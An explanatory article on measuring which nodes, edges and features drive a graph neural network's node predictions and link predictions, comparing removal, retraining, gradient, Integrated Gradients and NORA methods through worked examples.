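# Ranking the influencers of a node and the drivers of a predicted link in graph neural networks

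## What does a graph model compute, and what is an influencer or a driver?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about things from the connections between them. It might predict the topic of a scientific paper from the papers it cites, or whether two proteins interact from the interactions biologists already know. A single prediction can draw on hundreds of recorded facts, and people who rely on it often want to know which ones mattered. One way to find out is to remove the facts one at a time and measure how much the prediction changes. The facts whose removal changes it most rank highest. This works for several model designs, but how a fact is removed depends on the design, so we describe the designs first.

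A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Nodes usually also have features, which are numbers that describe the node on its own, such as which words occur in the paper. A computer stores this as two tables, a feature matrix $X$ with one row per node and an adjacency matrix $A$ with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. From here on, a "fact" means an edge, a node or a node's features.

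### Message passing

The standard description of these networks comes from chemistry. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wanted to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and noticed that at least eight earlier models fitted one scheme. Every node $v$ starts with a vector $h_v$ that holds its features. In each layer the node collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and computes a new vector from the sum and its old vector:

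$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv}), \qquad h_v^{\mathrm{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ denotes any features of the edge. $M$ and $U$ are functions that may differ from layer to layer. Training sets their weights, the numbers inside them. All nodes share these weights, so we can rerun a trained network on a slightly different graph without retraining it.

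Architectures differ in how much each message counts. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write this as a coefficient $c_{uv}$ in front of the message from $u$ to $v$. In a graph isomorphism network (GIN) the coefficient is always 1. In a graph convolutional network (GCN) it is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's degree (its number of edges, plus one because the node also counts as its own neighbour), so a message between two well-connected nodes counts for less. GATv2, an attention network, computes the coefficients from the node vectors and scales them to sum to one over each neighbourhood. In a GCN or GATv2 the coefficient on one edge depends on which other edges exist, so deleting an edge can give a different result from silencing only its message.

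After one layer, a node's vector depends on its neighbours. After two it depends on their neighbours too, since the neighbours' vectors had already absorbed them. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines the receptive field of a node $i$ as the smallest set of nodes $\mathcal{V}(i)$ for which

$$H_i = f(X_{\mathcal{V}(i)}, A_{\mathcal{V}(i)})$$

where $f$ is the network and $H_i$ its output for $i$. In words: cut the graph down to that piece, and the output for $i$ stays the same. With $k$ layers the piece is everything within $k$ steps. The reverse holds as well, as *HOPPER* (2026) points out: to bring in information from $r$ steps away, a network needs at least $r$ layers.

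Receptive fields grow quickly. If no node has more than $K$ neighbours, a network with $L$ layers has a field of at most

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L} K^l = \frac{K^{L+1}-1}{K-1}$$

nodes, a bound that *Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (2023) gives. For $K = 10$ that makes 111 nodes with two layers and 1,111 with three. Real fields are usually smaller, because neighbours tend to have neighbours in common. For ranking, the field is a welcome limit: a fact outside it cannot affect what the trained model outputs for the node, so nobody has to test it. There is one small leak. In a GCN, an edge that joins the outermost nodes of the field to nodes beyond still counts towards a degree, and through that degree it can shift the output a little.

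To predict something about a node, such as a paper's topic, the network turns the node's last vector into one score per possible answer. An influencer of the node is another node or an edge whose removal changes this output. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define the measurement for an edge $(i,j)$ under its usual name, occlusion:

$$\mathrm{Occ}_v(i,j) = \Phi(v;G) - \Phi(v;G \setminus (i,j))$$

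$\Phi(v;G)$ is the trained network's output for node $v$ on the graph $G$. An edge's effect on $v$ is this output minus the output of the same network when the edge is removed from $G$. The effect is positive if the edge raises the output and negative if it lowers it. Influencers are ranked by the absolute value of this effect.

### Predicting a link

In link prediction, a model takes two nodes $i$ and $j$ with no recorded edge between them and estimates the probability that an edge is missing or will appear. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023) describes the usual design, in which an encoder, most often a message-passing network, turns every node into a vector and a decoder turns two node vectors into a link score.

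In the classic version, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, introduced, the encoder is a two-layer GCN and the decoder is an inner product:

$$p(i,j) = \sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two node vectors. The decoder computes their inner product by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. The logistic function $\sigma$ then maps this sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Long vectors that point the same way get a high probability. A common alternative, cosine similarity, divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions matter.

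Kipf and Welling hid 15% of the links in each of three citation networks and tested how well their two models could tell the hidden links from random unconnected pairs. On the Cora network, the simpler model reached an AUC of 91.0% with the papers' features and 84.3% without them. (AUC is the chance that a hidden link scores above a random pair, so guessing gives 50%.) The gap was wider on Pubmed, where the same model reached 96.4% with features and 82.2% without. A ranking that covers only edges therefore leaves out features, which can matter a great deal to link prediction.

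A driver of a predicted link is a fact whose removal changes the score or the rank that the model gives to the link. Borile and colleagues have a toy graph small enough to work through by hand. It has five nodes and three edges: $a$ connects to $x$, $y$ and $z$, while $b$ connects to nothing. The features are $(0.5, 0.5)$ for $a$, $(1, 0)$ for $b$, $(1, 0)$ for $x$, $(0, 1)$ for $y$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for $z$. The encoder adds the average of the neighbours' features to a node's own, which gives $(1, 1)$ for $a$ and leaves $b$ at $(1, 0)$. The link in question is $a$–$b$. Taking out each edge in turn, and recomputing the average over the neighbours that remain, gives these values:

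| Edge removed | Vector of $a$ | Cosine with $b$ | Inner product with $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |
| $a$–$x$ | (0.75, 1.25) | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| $a$–$y$ | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| $a$–$z$ | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |

The edge to $x$ moves $a$ towards $b$, and removing it lowers the cosine by 0.19. The edge to $y$ moves $a$ away from $b$, and removing it raises the cosine by 0.15. The first edge is a driver for the link, the second is a driver against it, and the edge to $z$ is not a driver. With the cosine decoder, $x$ ranks first, but with the raw inner product, $x$ and $y$ tie at 0.25 each. Both columns use the same graph and encoder, so the order of the drivers depends on the decoder.

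In a real network, the candidate drivers of a predicted link come from the receptive fields of both end nodes, which roughly doubles the number of facts to test.

### Knowledge graphs and embedding models

In a knowledge graph, the edges have labels and the nodes are called entities. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, located in, Europe), an example from *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025). These graphs can be huge (Freebase, a general one, has hundreds of millions of triples), and most are missing facts. Completing a graph means answering queries like (France, located in, ?).

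The usual tool is an embedding model, which learns one vector for each entity and each relation and combines them with a fixed scoring formula. One such model, DistMult, has the formula

$$f(s, r, o) = \mathbf{e}_s^\top \mathbf{W}_r \mathbf{e}_o$$

as *Explainable Link Prediction for Emerging Entities in Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives it. The vectors $\mathbf{e}_s$ and $\mathbf{e}_o$ belong to the subject and the object, and $\mathbf{W}_r$ is a diagonal matrix that belongs to the relation, so the formula multiplies three lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the result. TransE, an older model, treats the relation as a shift: the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's.

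Training needs incorrect triples as well as correct ones. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) describes the common method, which replaces the subject or the object of a recorded triple with a random entity and adjusts the vectors so that recorded triples score high and corrupted ones score low. The trained model can then answer a query by scoring every candidate entity and sorting them by score.

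The place of an answer in that order is its rank. Lonardi and colleagues write it as

$$R(s,r,o) = 1 + \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}'} \mathbf{I}[\Phi(s,r,e) > \Phi(s,r,o)]$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's score and $\mathbf{I}$ counts 1 for each candidate $e$ that scores higher than the answer $o$. Rank 1 is best. The set $\mathcal{E}'$ leaves out entities that already complete a known triple. If the graph also contains (France, located in, Western Europe), then Western Europe does not count against Europe, since it is another right answer.

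Papers in this literature often summarize the ranks of a set of predictions with Hits@$k$ or the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Hits@$k$ is the number, or often the percentage, of predictions with rank $k$ or better. The MRR is the average of $1/R$. Lonardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two predictions that both start at rank 2, so the MRR is 0.5 and Hits@2 is 2. If one of them falls to rank 8, the MRR drops to 0.31 and Hits@2 to 1. If instead both fall to rank 3, the MRR is 0.33, almost the same, but Hits@2 is 0. The MRR is also more sensitive to changes near the top. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a prediction's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 0.17.

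A driver can affect a prediction's score without changing its rank, because the score may fall without any competitor overtaking it. The rank can also change while the score stays the same, if a competitor's score rises above it.

### The two meanings of "removed"

So far, "removal" has meant fixed-model removal, which is deleting a fact from the input of a trained model and running the model again without changing its weights. *From Priors to Predictions* (2025), which uses a graph neural network to model human reasoning, does this by freezing the network, deleting each edge in turn, and comparing the new output with the original.

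But the fact was probably also in the training data, where it helped shape the weights. In leave-one-out retraining, one deletes the fact from the training data instead, trains the model from scratch, and sees what the new model predicts. Lonardi and colleagues use this method to define a "necessary" explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, after retraining, worsens the rank of a prediction the most.

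So the word "removed" covers two questions. What does this trained model do without the fact in its input? And what would a model do that had never trained on it? For a graph neural network that trains on the same graph it later uses for predictions, a line of algebra shows how the answers relate. Write $\theta$ for the trained weights and $G$ for the graph, $\theta'$ and $G'$ for the same things without the fact, and $f$ for the output of interest. Then

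$$f(\theta', G') - f(\theta, G) = \big[f(\theta', G') - f(\theta, G')\big] + \big[f(\theta, G') - f(\theta, G)\big]$$

The right-hand bracket is the effect of fixed-model removal, and the left-hand bracket is the additional effect of retraining. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same split for an infinitesimal change in an edge's weight, and calls the retraining part "parameter shift" and the fixed-model part "message propagation".

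Fixed-model removal and retraining can give different results. Removing an edge outside a node's receptive field from a fixed model has exactly zero effect on that node. But the edge may have been used in training, and since all nodes share the weights, a model trained without it could produce a different output for the node. Conversely, an edge can matter a lot to the finished model, yet a model trained without it may learn to use another edge and reach the same prediction. Fixed-model removal is the right test for explaining why a deployed model produced an output, while retraining is the right test for whether a prediction would survive without a doubtful source. Retraining takes far more compute, because it needs one training run per fact where fixed-model removal needs one run of the finished network, so in practice most methods estimate its result instead.

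An embedding model stores what it learned from a triple in its vectors, so only retraining can remove that triple's influence. To score a triple, the model looks up the vectors of the two entities and the relation, as *Relational Message Passing for Fully Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2022) describes, and puts them into the formula. The DistMult formula above contains no adjacency matrix or list of neighbours, so deleting (France, borders, Germany) from the database after training leaves the score of (France, located in, Europe) exactly the same. The message-propagation part is zero for every fact in the graph, and fixed-model removal would rank all facts equally. The rank does use the graph to filter out known answers, so a careful test keeps the list of candidates fixed. These models have trouble with new entities for much the same reason, and *Model Graph Inductive Learning for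 Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) notes that new entities often require full retraining.

Some knowledge-graph models, such as R-GCN and CompGCN, run a message-passing encoder before the scoring formula. These models take the graph as input when they predict, so both questions make sense for them.

A ranking can be true to the model, showing what the model's output depends on, or true to the data, showing what the outcome depends on in the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that an applicant whose loan a bank's algorithm refused needs a ranking that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs one that is true to the data. Both kinds of removal measure what a model does, so a ranking based on them can be right about the model and still mislead about the world.

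## How are the influencers of a node ranked in a trained model?

Fixed-model removal needs only the trained network, the graph and a loop. To rank the influencers of a node $v$, a program takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the full graph and record its output for $v$.
2. List the candidates, which are the other nodes in the receptive field of $v$, or the edges in it.
3. Delete one candidate. A deleted node takes its edges with it.
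4. Run the network again with the same weights, and subtract the new output for $v$ from the recorded one.
5. Put the candidate back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.
6. Sort the candidates by the absolute size of the difference, and keep the signs.

The output has to be a single number, and the choice of number can change the ranking. Networks usually compute a raw score and then turn it into a probability. Suppose the raw score for a paper's topic is 2. Removing one citation lowers it to 1, and removing another instead raises it to 3.2. On raw scores the second citation ranks first, with a change of 1.2 against 1. But the logistic function maps the scores 2, 1 and 3.2 to probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.96, so on probabilities the first citation ranks first, with a change of 0.15 against 0.08. A probability near 1 can't rise much further, so facts that lower the output seem less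 important than they do on the raw scale.

The ranking takes one pass of the network per candidate, plus one for the baseline. Since $v$ itself is not a candidate, ranking all the other nodes in its receptive field takes as many passes as the field has nodes. Each pass only has to cover the receptive field, and the passes do not depend on each other, so a computer can run many at once. This is usually practical for a single prediction, but ranking the influencers of every node in a large graph takes a lot of computation.

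*From Priors to Predictions* (December 2025) has a recent use of the method. Its subject is a set of visual puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. The researchers turned the grids into graphs, trained small networks on them, and searched for graphs that led a network to the answers people had given, including the wrong ones. For each edge they removed from a frozen network, they ran the network ten times, computed the mean squared difference between the new and the original predicted colours, averaged the ten results, and rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1. (Repeating a pass only helps if something in it is random. Otherwise all ten give the same result.)

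In one puzzle, the solver has to complete a pinwheel by rotating a repeated shape. One network, whose graph had an edge between every pair of tiles, solved this and relied most on long diagonal edges, which fits a rule about rotation. A second network, whose graph had edges only between adjacent tiles, reproduced a common human mistake, mirroring the shape from left to right, and relied on short horizontal edges. This contrast is limited evidence that the networks followed different rules, because the second had no long diagonal edges to rely on.

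Another puzzle, in which the task is to colour in the region inside a green border, allows a fairer comparison because the correct network and the mistaken one worked from the same graph. This time the researchers removed nodes and measured the change over the remaining nodes. The enclosed tiles had high scores in the correct network, while the tiles that the mistaken network failed to colour had low scores in that network.

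The score is a squared difference, so it has no sign, and a fact that supports an answer can get the same score as one that opposes it. Rescaling also gives the top edge a 1 whether removing it has a large effect or almost none, so scores from different graphs are not comparable.

### A four-node example

Removal is slow because it repeats the whole computation for every candidate. A faster method uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all inputs. A small example shows where the two methods give different results.

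An example graph has four nodes and four arcs (directed edges): $c \to a$, $c \to b$, $a \to v$ and $b \to v$. Each node has one number as its feature, with $v = 0$, $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 3$. In each of the network's two layers, a node adds the values of its incoming neighbours to its own. After the first layer, $a$ holds $1 + 3 = 4$, $b$ holds $2 + 3 = 5$, and $v$ holds $0 + 1 + 2 = 3$. After the second, $v$ holds $3 + 4 + 5 = 12$, which is the output.

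If $b$ is removed, $a$ still has the value 4 after the first layer, but $v$ has only 1, so the output is $1 + 4 = 5$, a drop of 7. By the same arithmetic, removing $a$ lowers the output by 5 and removing $c$ lowers it by 6.

For the gradients, write the output as a formula in the four features:

$$\text{output} = v + 2a + 2b + 2c$$

Each coefficient is the number of routes by which a node's value reaches $v$. The value of $b$ can cross to $v$ in the first layer and stay there, or stay at $b$ in the first layer and cross in the second. The value of $c$ also has two routes, one through $a$ and one through $b$. The gradient for each of the three nodes is therefore 2. A common refinement multiplies the gradient by the feature, to account for the feature's size.

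| Node | Feature | Drop when removed | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| $c$ | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Removal ranks $b$ first, plain gradients give all three nodes the same score, and gradient times input ranks $c$ first. The methods disagree because $b$ contributes its own feature, which adds 4 to the output, and also relays the value of $c$, which adds another 3. Removing $b$ therefore lowers the output by 7, whereas gradient times input credits the relayed 3 to $c$. The network is linear, so gradient approximation error does not contribute to the disagreement.

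Setting the feature of $b$ to zero while leaving the node in place lowers the output by 4. So gradient times input correctly measures how much each node's features contribute to the output here, and its three values add up to 12. The removal scores add up to 18 because they count each of the two routes from $c$ twice, once for $c$ and once for the node that relays it. An analyst needs the removal scores to find out what would happen if an account, a paper or a protein were missing from the graph.

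### Influence distributions and random walks

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, built a measure of influence from gradients alone. In a real network the features of a node $y$ are a list of numbers, and so is the final vector of a node $x$. The gradients between them form a table, called the Jacobian, with one entry for every pair of an input number and an output number. The influence score $I(x,y)$ is the sum of the absolute values in that table. Dividing by the total over all nodes turns the scores into shares, which make up the influence distribution of $x$:

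$$I(x,y) = \sum_{p,q} \left| \frac{\partial h^{(k)}_{x,p}}{\partial h^{(0)}_{y,q}} \right|, \qquad I_x(y) = \frac{I(x,y)}{\sum_z I(x,z)}$$

Here $h^{(0)}_y$ is the vector of input features of $y$, $h^{(k)}_x$ is the vector of $x$ after the last of $k$ layers, and $p$ and $q$ index the entries of these vectors. In the four-node example, $v$ accounts for $1/7$ of its own influence distribution, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ account for $2/7$ each.

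Their main theorem concerns a GCN in which every node averages over itself and its neighbours. In expectation, the influence distribution of $x$ equals the distribution of a random walker's position after $k$ steps from $x$, where each step moves to a neighbour or stays put, with all options equally likely. The proof writes the Jacobian as a sum over $k$-step routes between $y$ and $x$. Each route's term combines the averaging factors (one over the number of nodes averaged), the network's weight matrices, and an on/off switch for each ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero. All routes pass through the same weight matrices. If all the switches also have the same chance of being on, the weights and switches contribute the same average factor to every route, and dividing by the total cancels it. The product of the averaging factors, summed over routes, is then the probability that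 the walker ends at $y$.

The four-node graph can show this too, if the network averages instead of adding. The walker starts at $v$ and moves against the arrows. From $v$ it stays or moves to $a$ or $b$, with probability $1/3$ each. From $a$ or $b$ it stays or moves to $c$, with probability $1/2$ each. After two steps it is at $c$ with probability $6/18$, at $a$ and $b$ with $5/18$ each, and at $v$ with $2/18$. These probabilities are also the coefficients of the four features in the averaging network's output. The furthest node, $c$, has the largest coefficient because each of the two routes to it has probability $1/3 \times 1/2 = 3/18$. Two routes also lead to $a$, and two to $b$, but one of each pair has a probability of only $1/3 \times 1/3 = 2/18$, because the walker first stays at $v$ and then has three options again.

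The assumption about the switches is strong because in a trained network they depend on the input. Xu and colleagues checked the result by eye. They trained GCNs with two, four and six layers on the Cora citation network and compared heat maps of the influence distributions with those of the random walks. The maps look much alike. For networks with residual connections, which carry a node's old vector forward into the next layer, the influence distributions resembled those of a random walk with a higher chance of staying at its current node.

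To the extent that the theorem holds, the influence distribution is poorly suited to explaining a particular prediction. The learned weights cancel out, so two networks trained on different labels would give a node the same influencers. The distribution describes how information can travel through the graph and depends very little on what the network learned to do with that information. It also has no sign and isn't specific to the predicted class, because it adds up effects on every entry of the final vector, including entries that have little to do with that class.

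The theorem does help predict when a ranking will be informative. In a densely connected part of a graph, a random walk soon spreads almost evenly over the nodes, and the number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a Google+ network, where a walk from the core soon covers nearly the whole graph, while a walk from a sparse, tree-like part stays among a few nodes until it reaches the core. In a deep graph neural network, a node in the core may therefore have thousands of influencers of nearly equal strength, and their order would mean little.

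### One node's effect on all the others

The question can also run the other way. An analyst may want to know which account on a social network has the greatest effect on everyone else, which means ranking nodes by what they do to other nodes' predictions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, define this with removal. For a node $r$, the influence is

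$$F(r) = \sum_{i \neq r} \left\lVert g(G)_i - g(G_{-r})_i \right\rVert_1$$

where $g(G)_i$ is the list of class probabilities that the trained network gives node $i$, $G_{-r}$ is the graph without $r$ and its edges, and the double bars add up the absolute changes over the classes. For link prediction, the sum runs over the links to be predicted, except those that touch $r$, and adds the absolute changes in their probabilities.

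One example Li and colleagues give is political leaning on Twitter, where they ask how other users' leanings would differ if an account had never existed. The question is about the real users, and the trained network is only a proxy for them. Li and colleagues considered retraining the network for each removal, but decided against it because the patterns of message spreading the network had learned should be fairly stable.

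Computing $F$ for all nodes takes one pass over the graph per node. Their largest network has 169,343 papers and more than a million citations, so it needs one pass for each paper. The removals took up to 41 hours in their experiments, so they propose an approximation called NORA, which needs one forward and one backward pass for all nodes together.

NORA avoids the mistake that gradient times input made in the four-node example by counting what a node sends in each layer. Node $b$ sends $v$ its feature, 2, in the first layer and 5, which includes the value from $c$, in the second. The total is 7, the same as the drop when $b$ is removed. Node $a$ sends 1 and then 4, for a total of 5. Node $c$ sends two messages of 3 in the first layer, for a total of 6, and nothing it sends in the second can reach $v$. These totals also match the drops on removal, so counting the lost messages reproduces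 removal exactly in this graph.

In a full network, removing $r$ has three effects. Its messages disappear, its neighbours' averaging factors change because they have one neighbour fewer, and the neighbours' own vectors change, which passes the disturbance on. NORA estimates the first effect with gradients, at every layer. It estimates the second from node degrees alone, and it handles the third by repeating the argument one layer further back. The result is

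$$F(r) \approx k\,t_r + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} m_{r,l}\; s_r^{\,L-1-l}$$

$$m_{r,l} = \frac{d_r}{d_r + \beta} \left\lVert \Big( f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{r,l}} \Big) \circ h_{r,l} \right\rVert_p, \qquad s_r = 1 - \frac{d_r}{(N-1)(d+\beta)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of nodes, $d_r$ the degree of $r$ and $d$ the average degree. The vector $f$ is the sum of all nodes' predictions, and $h_{r,l}$ is the vector of $r$ after layer $l$. The main term, $m_{r,l}$, is the estimated effect of the lost messages and is again a gradient times a value. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry, and the bars mean a norm, usually the sum of absolute values. The extra $f$ in front of the gradient gives more weight to classes with high predicted probabilities. The term $t_r$ is the degree-based estimate of how the averaging factors change, $s_r$ is a correction that is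 close to 1 in a large graph, and $k$ and $\beta$ are constants to tune.

The fraction $d_r/(d_r+\beta)$ corrects for double counting. In the example, the gradient for the feature of $b$ is 2 because one of its routes stays at $b$ in the first layer. But the message that $b$ sends in the second layer already includes that route, so without a correction $b$ would score $4 + 5 = 9$. NORA approximates the correction by assuming that all nodes have equal degrees, vectors and gradients, which the paper calls a rough assumption.

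A second assumption, which matters more for some uses, is that removing a node moves all the other predictions in the same direction. The definition of $F$ takes absolute values node by node and then adds them, but NORA uses the gradient of the summed predictions, where opposite changes cancel. If an account pushes half of its followers to the left and half to the right, the definition gives it a large influence, while NORA could underrate it. This is a weakness in a study of political influence, where some accounts may be polarizing.

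Li and colleagues tested NORA's approximation on four citation networks and two Twitter datasets by correlating it with the true removal scores. For a GCN that predicts paper topics, the Pearson correlation was 0.90 on Cora and CiteSeer, 0.93 on PubMed and 0.96 on the largest network. For predicted links, it was between 0.93 and 0.98. The best alternative was usually a learned mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that an optimizer adjusts to change the predictions as much as possible. Its correlation was 0.85 to 0.90 on the same topic predictions. The mask did better than NORA in three of the four Twitter tests. In the fourth, NORA had its lowest correlation, 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the mask.

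These correlations measure how well the scores fit a straight line over all nodes. In networks where a few hubs have far more influence than other nodes, the hubs can produce a high correlation even when the remaining nodes are poorly ranked. Li and colleagues report a running time of less than a minute for NORA, but this leaves out the time to compute true removal scores for a validation set. Someone who applies the method to a new graph would have to run some real removals before tuning the constants.

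This matters less to a user who only wants the most influential nodes, because they can pick out a few hundred candidates with NORA and then rank those by the effect of actually removing each one. *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025) uses NORA's node scores to derive the influence of edges, as part of a method for making a trained network forget chosen edges.

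### Edge gradients and Integrated Gradients

Edges have no features to differentiate, but each can have a weight. Give every edge $(i,j)$ a weight $\omega_{ij}$ that multiplies its message, set all the weights to 1, and take the gradient of the output with respect to the weight:

$$\mathrm{Grad}_v(i,j) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \omega_{ij}} \Phi(v;G)$$

The edge gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to an edge's weight, measured at weight 1. One forward and one backward pass give it for every edge. The network's parameters stay fixed, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of retraining. Edge removal compares the output at weight 1 with the output at weight 0, and it agrees with the gradient if the output is linear between those two weights.

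In the four-node example it does. With weights on the arcs, the output is

$$v + 2\omega_{av}\,a + 2\omega_{bv}\,b + \omega_{av}\omega_{ca}\,c + \omega_{bv}\omega_{cb}\,c$$

No weight appears squared, so the output is linear in each weight when the others stay at 1. The edge gradient of $b \to v$, $2b + c = 7$, therefore equals the drop in output that removing that arc causes.

Even in a linear network, the output can be a nonlinear function of an edge's weight, because a message can cross the same edge twice. Suppose that two nodes, each with feature 1, share an undirected edge of weight $\omega$, and the network again has two adding layers. A node's value can travel to its neighbour and back, so the output for either node is $1 + 2\omega + \omega^2$, which is 4 with the edge ($\omega = 1$) and 1 without it ($\omega = 0$). Removing the edge lowers the output by 3, but the gradient at $\omega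 = 1$ is 4.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for neural networks in general, uses the slope along a whole path. It starts from a baseline, here a graph with all edge weights at 0, raises all the weights together to 1, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_v(i,j) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(v;\alpha A)}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

$\alpha A$ is the adjacency matrix with every entry multiplied by $\alpha$. In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and takes the mean, so the amount of computation depends on the number of steps and very little on the number of edges. The scores of all the edges add up to the difference between the output on the full graph and the output on the graph without edges, a property called completeness.

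| Arc | Drop when removed | Edge gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b \to v$ | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| $a \to v$ | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| $c \to a$ | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| $c \to b$ | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 18 | 18 | 12 |

All three methods give the same order here, but their scores mean different things. The route from $c$ through $b$ contributes 3 to the output and needs both of its arcs. Removal assigns the full 3 to each arc, because deleting either one breaks the route. Integrated Gradients assigns half of the 3 to each arc, so that the scores add up to the output of 12. Shapley values, another way to divide a joint effect, give the same split in this example.

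In August 2025, He and colleagues published a paper showing when an edge's gradient exactly equals the effect of removing the edge. In a linear network with a single layer, the two are always equal, and gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also give the same values. In deeper linear networks, the result holds layer by layer when each edge has a separate weight in each layer, so that deleting it from layer 2 leaves it in place in layer 1. No message then passes through the same weight twice, so the output is linear in each weight. The gradient equals the effect of removing the edge from that layer, the effects of all edges in a layer add up to the output, and removing several edges from one layer changes the output by the sum of their scores. The theorem does not extend to removing an edge from the input graph, which deletes it from all layers at once. The two-node example above shows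 how the equality fails in that case.

Most networks in use are not linear, and in those with ReLUs, gradients can miss an arc's influence. Suppose $v$ receives 2 over one arc and −3 over another, and a ReLU turns the sum, −1, into an output of 0. A small change to either arc's weight leaves the sum negative, so both gradients are zero. Integrated Gradients also assigns zero to both arcs, because the sum stays negative as their weights increase together from zero to their full values. Only removal detects that the second arc was holding the output down, because deleting it raises the output to 2.

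Experiments can show how often such cases arise. He and colleagues first generated random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and trained a four-layer network to predict how many steps separate a node from the nearest infection. They then compared the lists of edge scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The scores from gradients and from removal were highly similar in all four layers, although the network was not linear. They ran the same comparison on three architectures (GCN, GAT and GIN) with one to five layers and eight real datasets, and report that these results also support the theorem. Some of these networks predicted poorly, with accuracies below 50% in most cases on three small datasets of university web pages. The two scoring methods can still be compared on a poor predictor, but those results are weaker evidence about the networks that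 people would deploy.

A simpler experiment tested the sign of each edge's influence. The graph had 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten blue and the rest grey, and a one-layer linear network learned to tell whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Edge gradients gave the right explanation, as they were positive for edges to one colour, negative for edges to the other, and near zero for edges to grey nodes. GNNExplainer, a popular method that learns a mask over the edges, kept almost exactly the edges with positive gradients and set the others to zero. Its masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a list marking the positive gradients. Such a mask does not distinguish edges that oppose the prediction from irrelevant ones, whereas removing an edge or computing its gradient would show the difference.

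He and colleagues also tested whether an edge's gradient at full weight holds at lower weights. They lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether its gradient changed sign. In node classification, this happened for only a small percentage of edges, slightly more in the more nonlinear networks, but in classification of whole graphs, such as molecules, it happened for almost all of them. When the gradient changes sign, lowering the edge's weight can first raise the output and then lower it, so the gradient at full weight may give the wrong direction for the effect of removing the edge. Edge gradients are therefore a reasonable first filter for the influencers of a node, and checking the top-ranked edges by actually removing them takes only one more pass per edge.

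## What exactly happens when an edge is removed?

In many networks, "removing an edge" can mean two operations, which can rank the same edges differently. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, such as degrees and attention weights. Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph but sets its message to zero, so the other messages keep their coefficients. The removal loop described earlier performs structural deletion. Edge gradients, which put a weight on each message, approximate message suppression. Checking an edge gradient by deleting the edge may therefore compare two different quantities.

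Di Mauro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a node $v$ that averages the messages from three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with a coefficient of 1/3. Structural deletion of the arcs from $a$ and $b$ leaves $c$ as the only neighbour, with a coefficient of 1. Message suppression on the same two arcs keeps the coefficient of $c$ at 1/3. Suppose the messages from $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 2 and 6, with an average of 3. Structural deletion raises the result to 6, so the two arcs appear to have been lowering the value, while message suppression reduces it to 2, so they appear to have been raising it.

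An edge can also matter through the averaging alone. If the message from $a$ were 0, suppressing it would change nothing, but deleting its arc would raise the average from 2.7 to 4.

Something similar happens in a GCN. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that deleting an edge blocks its message and also increases the coefficients of adjacent edges, because both end nodes now have a lower degree. With the coefficient $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where degrees include self-loops, a node that goes from three neighbours to two gives each remaining neighbour about 15% more weight, compared with 0.5% for a node that goes from 100 to 99. For single edges, the choice of operation should therefore matter most around nodes with few neighbours.

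### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give the same output if every layer of the network meets two conditions. The function that combines the messages must absorb zeros, meaning that an extra message of zero never changes its result, and the coefficient of a surviving message must not depend on which other edges exist. The proof also assumes that the network computes its output only from the final node vectors.

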